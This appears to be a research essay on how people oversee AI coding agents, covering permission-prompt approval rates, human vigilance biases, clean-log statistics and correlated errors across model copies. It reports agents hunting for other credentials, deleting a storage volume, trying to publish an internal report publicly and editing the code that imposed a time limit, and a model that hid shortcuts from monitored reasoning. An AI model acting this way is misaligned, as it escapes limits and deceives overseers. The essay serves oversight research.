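Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so people reviewing this way would add little as a backup to the classifier.

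Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or habit may explain the drop, but they cannot explain why people missed 83% near the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop would be due to differences between testers rather than time spent working.

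Anthropic was testing its own product, which gave it a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, since none of the code was theirs, and an engineer working on a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's March tests, however, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. These limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

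Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their percentage would be lower even if the agent did just as much damage.

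Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

None of these figures separates exploration from routine work, and most prompts probably concern ordinary steps such as running tests. People might look harder at an unfamiliar command, or they might approve it because they cannot tell what it does. In one clearly exploratory case in Anthropic's incident log from March, an agent hit a login error and then searched settings and files for other access tokens it could use. Someone approving those searches one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them, even though together they could give the agent access meant for a different job.

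### Rare dangers are easy to miss

People often miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect also occurs among professionals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only reason.

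This could help explain Anthropic's results. Testers may have started out expecting permission prompts to be harmless, and each harmless prompt would have strengthened that expectation. Relying on small samples, which leads people to neglect rare disasters, would have a similar effect.

However, search experiments hide the target among other items, while a permission prompt shows a single command. A tester who approved a dangerous command either did not read it or did not recognise the danger, and we cannot tell which from Anthropic's results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a possible cause that fits prompts better. People who nearly always give the same answer can get into the habit of giving it too quickly, which would look much like clicking "approve" without reading.

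To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary how often dangerous prompts appear. Anthropic showed every tester only one dangerous prompt, so its study is consistent with the low-prevalence effect but does not establish it.

Monitoring a running agent may be even harder. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening, where an image stays in view until the person moves on, from vigilance tasks, where a signal appears only briefly. Watching a fast-moving log resembles a vigilance task because a warning sign may scroll past before anyone notices it, whereas a permission prompt stays open until someone answers it.

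### Near misses that look like successes

An auditor who notices a dangerous action may still draw the wrong lesson from it if it did no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were clearly different.

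In a second set of studies, participants managed a simulated mission in which a vehicle's wheels could fail. Everyone saw the same failure data, but only some read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it made riskier choices. They seemed to feel safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. Similarly, some people in the experiments on rare disasters took gambles even though they overestimated the danger.

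Professional experience may not prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both risk experts and the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after near misses. Even obvious luck can make people bolder. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had guessed more coin tosses correctly placed riskier bets on the next ones.

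In Anthropic's test, the testers never saw a dangerous command run and turn out harmless, so such near misses cannot explain the results. They could matter in ordinary use, where a developer might approve a risky deletion, see no damage and approve the next one more readily. Anthropic's approval rates do not show whether this happens.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an agent tries to delete a live database but lacks permission. If an engineer deliberately withheld that permission, the failed attempt is some evidence that the safeguard works. But if the attempt failed only because the agent's credential happened to expire the day before, the next one may succeed. In both cases the auditor has learned that the agent will try to delete live data, which they would not know from a run where it never tried.

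How auditors describe a near miss may also affect what people learn from it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment about hurricanes in which people took fewer precautions after reading about a near miss that did no damage, but not after reading about one with obvious bad consequences. An auditor could therefore record what a failed command would have destroyed, instead of writing only "permission denied". Nobody seems to have tested this with AI logs.

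### Judging a decision by its result

Reviewers usually know how an action turned out, which makes it harder to judge whether the agent should have taken it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

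Across all the matched cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 points higher. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably reduced the difference.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The outcome shifted ratings by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count. So telling auditors to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

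Outcome bias matters when people review what an agent has done, but it does not explain why they approve dangerous commands, because they approve them before anything has happened. If an agent deletes two storage volumes without checking what they contain, it has made the same mistake twice, even if one volume was empty and the other held customer records. An auditor influenced by the outcome would probably pass the first deletion and fail the second.

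Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey pointed out that a bad outcome may suggest a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Outcomes also help people estimate how often a type of action goes wrong. An auditor could keep the two uses separate by first rating the agent's decision from a log that omits the outcome, then using the outcome to update the estimated failure rate.

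### How much a clean log can prove

Even a perfect auditor can learn only a limited amount from a log with no harm in it. Suppose an agent completes 300 runs and none of them causes harm. If the true chance of harm per run is p, the chance of 300 harmless runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the log leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a log only 5% of the time:

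(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The agent could therefore still cause harm in about 1 run in 100. Dividing 3 by the number of harmless runs gives a quick estimate of how high this rate could be.

This assumes that the auditor notices every harmful run. If they notice only a share s of them, the equation becomes (1 − s × p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and the limit rises. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's test as examples, although reading a log is a different task from answering a prompt.

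| Share of harmful runs the auditor notices | Highest plausible harm rate after 300 runs with no reported harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 89% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 20% |

The calculation also relies on the assumption that future runs will resemble past ones. This is less likely to hold for a new model or an unfamiliar task. It is also less likely to hold when an agent explores, because the agent is then trying things that are not in the log.

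Near misses can reveal a risk even when no harm has occurred. An agent might try to delete live data in 4% of its runs and fail nine times out of ten because it happens to lack permission. It would then do harm in 0.4% of runs, so there is a 30% chance that 300 runs would include no harm. But those runs would probably contain about 11 failed attempts, which would give plenty of warning to an auditor who counted near misses as well as harm.

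### Right answers from wrong methods

Harm is usually easier to spot than a bad method that happened to work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents such as Claude Code on routine analyses. One agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on or off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then combine the averages. Its final numbers were close enough to the correct ones to pass.

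When the scientists checked how the agent had reached its results, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a false result.

Another task required an agent to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible. The researcher checked the labels by plotting the left and right legs together, because they should alternate when a fly walks. But that check would not catch a one-frame shift, since the legs would still alternate.

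These cases come from a single laboratory, so they show how errors escape notice but not how often this happens. The team examined the agents' work only after each run, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what a monitor would need to look for than of how well people monitor.

Reading everything agents write is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

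A shorter alternative is to ask the agent to explain what it did, but Passi and Singh warn that its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Google reported in October 2026 that when it accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts mentioned in its written reasoning, the model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them there less often. An auditor therefore needs a record of the agent's actions as well as its explanations.

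Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs most likely to reveal a problem, and letting them click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. For a coding agent, a useful summary might list every deletion, every new credential and every attempt to get around a limit. They mention The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, which responded to a time limit by trying to edit the code that imposed it. An auditor who saw only the finished experiment could miss this, but a list of attempts to get around limits would reveal it.

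### Reviewing plans instead of commands

People seem more willing to challenge an agent's plan than its individual commands. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans appear less often than prompts, and they describe the purpose of the work as well as the next step. If the agent that searched for access tokens had presented a plan to "find another credential that works", users could have questioned it more easily than a series of file searches.

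However, users may reject a plan because they want a different design or have changed their minds about the task, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people are better at spotting danger in plans. Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts. A similar study could add a dangerous step to a plan and measure how many people notice it.

Passi and Singh note that agents also often revise their plans as they work, and that small early mistakes can grow. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete a storage volume only after it ran into a credential mismatch, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Plan review would need a rule that the agent must get approval again before it takes any important action the plan did not cover.

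A useful exploration plan would list what the agent is trying to learn, which actions it will try, where it will try them and when it will stop. The overseer could then judge whether the information is worth the risk, which is hard to do from a single command.

Choosing how much detail to put in an agent's instructions is also a problem. The biology team debated whether to keep instructions short or spell out the method. Short instructions made an agent's assumptions easier to see but left more room for mistakes. Detailed instructions could supply so much of the solution that success revealed little about the agent's own judgement. An overseer who writes a very detailed plan may therefore prevent some errors but learn less about what the agent would do without it.

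### Planting test cases

Occasionally planting dangerous cases might keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with students searching for a letter T among similar shapes. In the first experiment, 102 students completed 250 trials, of which 10% contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback after each, in which a T appeared either every time or half the time, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms.

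The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all 50 planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. When 10 of the 50 were Os, students also improved slightly at finding Os. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in planted trials, but did not look at more items overall.

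Planting only deletion commands might make reviewers better at noticing deletions but not data leaks. The dangers that exploration reveals are especially hard to plant because the overseer may not know about them yet.

Planted cases do not always improve on other checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners did not detect more cancers with planted cases than when two people screened each image. Airports in many countries already add images of fake weapons to baggage scans, but according to Becker and colleagues, they do so mainly to train staff and measure performance.

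In AI oversight, too, the best reason to use planted cases may be to measure how many problems auditors catch. If an auditor catches 25 of 50 planted problems, an employer can estimate that they notice roughly half and use that figure in the clean-log calculation. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted problems are easier to see than real ones.

Some simpler remedies have had limited success. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, so a compulsory five-second pause before approving a command may achieve little. They also report that showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, giving different rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency mattered more than its reward.

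Changing the question was more promising. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. The effect returned in a later experiment when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An auditor could similarly pick the riskiest command in each run, but might still dismiss it too readily. Testing that command in a sandbox would avoid relying on the auditor to decide whether it is dangerous.

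### Automated checks with human appeal

In auto mode, the classifier checks the actions first and a person gets involved only when the agent is stuck, which reverses the usual arrangement. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026.

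At Anthropic, an agent once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

If a person reviewed only the actions that a classifier blocked, a much larger share of what they saw would be dangerous. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would block about 49 actions, around nine of them dangerous. The reviewer would see one dangerous action in every five or six, instead of one in 1,000. The low-prevalence experiments suggest that this should help, though nobody has shown that it does for permission prompts. The example also combines rates from two separate tests.

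But the reviewer never sees what the classifier misses, so overseers would still need to check a random sample of the actions it allowed. Outside tests can also expose gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the examples, including a set that Anthropic never saw. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the classifier may miss an agent's ordinary mistakes at a different rate.

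Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to allow a dangerous action. A person hearing an appeal of the classifier's decision would probably read those explanations and might find them convincing. It may be safer for the reviewer to look at the action and the user's original request before reading them.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The August test compared the classifier with typical testers and did not measure how well careful experts would review a few important actions with enough time.

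Passi and Singh argue that organisations must give reviewers more than time: they also need access to the records, relevant expertise and the authority to stop an agent or cancel its credentials. Without these, a reviewer may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

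## Where people's intuitions about exploration do not fit AI agents

An overseer who has to guess from an agent's plan or log what it will try next can be misled by imagining a person in the same position, which is the easiest way to guess. An agent can take far more actions than a person, take them faster and run as thousands of copies. It lacks the fear that comes with having a body, and it may work in systems its overseer has never used.

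### Small risks at large scale

Suppose every action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n actions include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

| Who acts | Actions | Average number of harmful actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one day | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One person, 250 working days | 25,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
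| One agent | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 agents, 1,000 actions each | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The person would do harm about once every 1,000 working days, or four years, and could reasonably regard their habits as safe. If 1,000 agents had the same habits, they would do harm about ten times in a million actions. To bring their combined risk over those actions down to the person's daily risk of 0.1%, each action would have to be 10,000 times safer.

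The speed of AI agents leaves less time to correct a mistake. If each agent acts every ten seconds, the group will finish its million actions in under three hours and do harm about every 17 minutes. An overseer who takes an hour to notice the first harmful action and change the limits can expect three or four more by then. Checking every action beforehand is also impractical, because at five seconds per action it would take one person 174 eight-hour days.

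Scale also makes safe tests more valuable, because 1,000 agents can all use the result of one test run in an isolated copy of a system. An overseer who thinks on the scale of one person's work could therefore allow too many risky actions and too few safe tests.

### Copies that share an error

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that on 1% of days, something that affects all the agents, such as a change in a storage provider's software, makes every copy misread a command. On those days each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm, and on other days no action does harm. The average risk is still 1 in 100,000 per action.

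| 1,000 agents taking 1,000 actions each per day | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful actions per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day without harm | 0.005% | 99% |
| Average number of harmful actions on the worst 1% of days | 19 | 1,000 |

Independent errors would almost certainly appear on the first day. The shared error has a 37% chance of staying hidden for 100 days, and when it appears it could do more damage in a day than the backups and support staff can handle. A clean log is also weaker evidence, because a thousand harmless runs on one day are about as useful as a single run for detecting a shared error that occurs only on certain days.

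One precaution would be to let ten agents start before the rest. On a bad day they would do harm about ten times, which would almost certainly reveal the problem before the other 990 began.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often models get the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models, where 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

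equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. By the same formula, 1,000 copies would be equivalent to only 1.5. These figures come from forecasting questions and could be quite different for agents taking exploratory actions.

Using better models, or models from several companies, may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

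People share errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by coding agents and also found that many failed together. The paper warns that a model will tend to overlook the same security flaws it tends to create, so an overseer who has one copy of a model check another may get little protection.

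### Caution without fear

A person about to delete live data may feel afraid and check again. Mahajan and colleagues proposed that people have a separate fear system that pushes them to withdraw. A language model has no bodily fear response, so its caution has to come from its training and instructions.

A model's reported feelings are a poor guide to how cautiously it chooses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compared ten models' reported feelings about winning and losing money with their choices. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, their reported feelings about gains and losses differed in strength, but their choices mostly showed no such difference.

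A lack of fear does not necessarily make a model reckless. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, with 764 people in a foraging game. Players chose among nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of being caught by a predator, and players had to learn that risk from experience. Some copies of the model received a persona, a short description of their attitude to risk.

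| Player | Average location (1 to 9) | Share of rounds in which the predator caught the player |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 32.7% |
| Model without a persona | 4.3 | 23.8% |
| Model with a cautious persona | 3.1 | 14.5% |
| Model with a neutral persona | 4.5 | 26.6% |
| Model with a risk-seeking persona | 7.2 | 58.1% |

Without a persona, the model was more cautious than people, and its copies differed from one another about half as much as people did. The predator caught the model four times as often with the risk-seeking persona as with the cautious one. The risk-seeking persona also raised the average reward to 14.7 points a round, compared with 11.4 for people, so an overseer who looked only at the score might have considered it an improvement. Okada and colleagues warn that a seemingly minor change to a persona could accidentally make an agent take excessive risks.

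Newer models also vary less than people. Sun, Min and colleagues (*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money. Each participant rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. The models' attitudes to risk fell within a narrow part of the human range. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

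A team of engineers usually includes both bold and timid people, who can question each other's decisions, whereas a thousand copies of one model vary much less. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found stable differences between models, so replacing one model with another could change how much risk an agent takes even if its instructions stay the same.

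### Systems the overseer does not know

Agents can now work out how some unfamiliar systems behave with less trial and error than people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced games without instructions, in which players have to discover the controls, rules and goal. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures came from tests with about 500 members of the public.

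The model achieved this with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. In the standard set-up, where it could keep only its visible notes, it scored 62.7%.

The scoring rewards players for using few actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit for that level, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this favours planning over trial and error. The result shows that a model can learn a game's rules from few actions, but not that it would choose safe actions. The rules also contain no randomness, and a wrong move harms nobody.

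The model's notes suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar system could be hard to audit. The model invented a shorthand for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which described changes to coloured parts of a game. An overseer who did not know the game could not tell whether this was a sensible plan. When the model could also run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, and an auditor would have to understand those too.

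### Where models explore less or differently

Models that do well when a game has a goal to find may still explore narrowly when they have to decide what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Afterwards, they took a surprise test on all six.

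People gradually learned several recipes and averaged 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions successfully more often than people during the game, largely by repeating what they already knew, but did worse on the test. Copies of the same model also behaved much alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, got a nearly perfect test score, so narrow exploration is not a fixed property of language models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and asking it to reason step by step reduced its drop on the test.

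Another weakness is choosing what to test. In a task from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players had between 2 and 15 presses to find the 90% button. People succeeded about 61% of the time, about as often as the best model and not far below the 68% that a perfect player would achieve.

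Several models drew conclusions from their results at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press next. Longer reasoning raised the success rate by 10.9 percentage points by improving the models' conclusions, but by only 3.0 points by improving their choice of tests. An overseer might therefore trust an agent to interpret a test but still check which test it chooses. GPT-6 Astra is newer than these models and may choose tests better.

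Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that models that reasoned before answering explored about as much as people when choosing between two slot machines with fixed average payouts. With four machines whose average payouts kept changing, the models sought out the machines with more uncertain payouts less effectively than people did.

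Models can also settle on a choice too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two partners, but they typically committed to one within a few rounds, often the worse one. This looks like a learning trap, but the study did not compare the agents with people. Training may contribute to the problem. Ye and colleagues found that training one small model to complete tasks reduced the share of its surroundings it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%.

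### Human errors in models

Models can neglect rare disasters as people do, though perhaps for different reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) used the payoffs of Teodorescu and Erev's Rare Disasters game, in which the risky option usually gains a little but loses on average. People chose it 71% of the time, and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose it 74% to 90% of the time.

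After a large loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People's reactions lasted longer and were less regular. They were most likely to take the risk three rounds after the loss, then gradually became more careful again. If agents still behave like those models, an overseer who sees an agent avoid a command right after a failure should not assume the caution will last.

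Newer reasoning models may be less prone to this error. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, described by either their odds or a list of past results. Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, usually picked the gamble with the higher average in both cases. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were much less consistent. But the models did not have to collect the past results themselves, so the study cannot show whether they would stop exploring too early or too late if they did.

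### The attraction of randomness

People and some algorithms share another weakness, which AI researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for seeing new or unexpected things can get stuck in front of a screen of random pictures, because it never learns to predict them.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people get stuck in the same way. The 57 participants moved among 61 images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each participant had to reach a goal five times. In practice, each could find only one goal, whose value varied between participants. One disk led away from the goals into a set of 50 images that appeared at random.

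Participants who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, but they kept returning to the random images, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some of those who had found the 4-franc goal also explored the random images, although they knew that no goal was worth more. At least 75% of participants could later draw each link on the main route to the goal, so they were not simply lost.

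The researchers compared algorithms with three kinds of internal reward. Novelty rewards images the agent has rarely seen, surprise rewards results it did not expect, and information gain rewards results that change its beliefs about how the environment works. A fair coin shows how surprise and information gain differ. Someone who starts with no idea of the coin's bias might raise their estimate of heads from 50% to 67% after one head. After 100 evenly split flips, another head raises it by only half a percentage point. Each flip is still just as hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise keeps flipping, while one rewarded for information gain has little reason to continue.

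Novelty explained people's behaviour best. A model based on it correctly predicted more than 60% of their choices in the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the model had about 30 adjustable settings, and the researchers regard it as a summary of what people did, not necessarily of how they think.

A coding agent rewarded for novelty could keep running a command that prints a random identifier, because each output is new. An overseer who counted new results would think the agent was exploring well. Developers can avoid this by rewarding information gain instead, but that alone would not make exploration safe, because a command that destroys something can also be very informative.

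### How far the laboratory results apply

The laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how overseers behave, even though overseers are people. Horowitz and Plonsky paid participants £0.75 for about five minutes, plus a chance to win another £0.50. Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited participants with an average age of 24 through a university campus website. An engineer may oversee an agent for months, and a mistake could destroy a customer's records.

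It is unclear whether these differences make overseers more or less prone to error than players. Higher stakes might make overseers more careful, while months of uneventful work might make them less attentive. Professionals do make some of the same errors. Baggage screeners miss rare targets, and NASA employees rated near misses much like successes. The evidence that people ignore expanders or fall into learning traps comes only from games, so it is a weaker basis for predicting what overseers will do.

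The design of a game also affects whether people seem too cautious or too curious. In the threshold experiments, players stayed close to options they knew when one bad result could end the round. In the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, a wrong turn only wasted time, and people explored too much.

Perhaps the largest difference is that players explore for their own benefit. An overseer may get the blame for an accident but little credit for a useful discovery, which could make them too strict. If approving a request saves them work, they could instead become too lenient.

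Sharing responsibility may also matter. Okada and colleagues took their human data from a study by Deng, Garg and Mobbs, in which pairs of people foraged together and split the results. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. After a predator caught a pair, the more cautious partner tended to blame the bolder one. An overseer might similarly blame an agent for an action the overseer had approved, and so learn less from the accident. But the partners in that study had an equal say, and neither supervised the other.

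### The missing experiment

In a direct test, people would set, show or audit the limits for an exploring agent. Two studies come close. Anthropic's testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, but they did not set its limits, and the dangerous command was unrelated to exploration. Kazantzidis and colleagues had people train a robot that was learning to navigate, but everyone could see the danger.

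UK AISI has called for trials that compare ways of auditing, including using AI tools to help auditors find real vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code. Such trials would be useful, but they would not show how people set boundaries on exploration or how they demonstrate careful exploration.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulated computer system where they know how dangerous each command is. Most commands would be harmless, a few would do permanent damage, and some safe tests would reveal which other commands were safe. Some participants would explore the system themselves. Others would write limits for an AI agent, record demonstrations for it or audit its log. The researchers would measure the damage done and the useful commands never tried, because an overseer could otherwise get a perfect score by banning everything.

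Researchers could also vary what participants had seen beforehand, such as an early accident or a long harmless run, and whether they oversaw one agent or 1,000 copies with a shared error. Professional engineers should take part alongside online workers, and sessions spread over several weeks would show whether attention fades. The experiment would need about 390 people per group to reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of dangerous actions that people allow.

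The main comparison should be between groups, because individual exploration scores vary too much from one session to the next. If a long run without harm makes players too bold but leaves overseers as strict as before, the experiments on rare disasters would be a poor guide to oversight. Employers would have much better reason to rely on those experiments if the run affected both groups in the same way.
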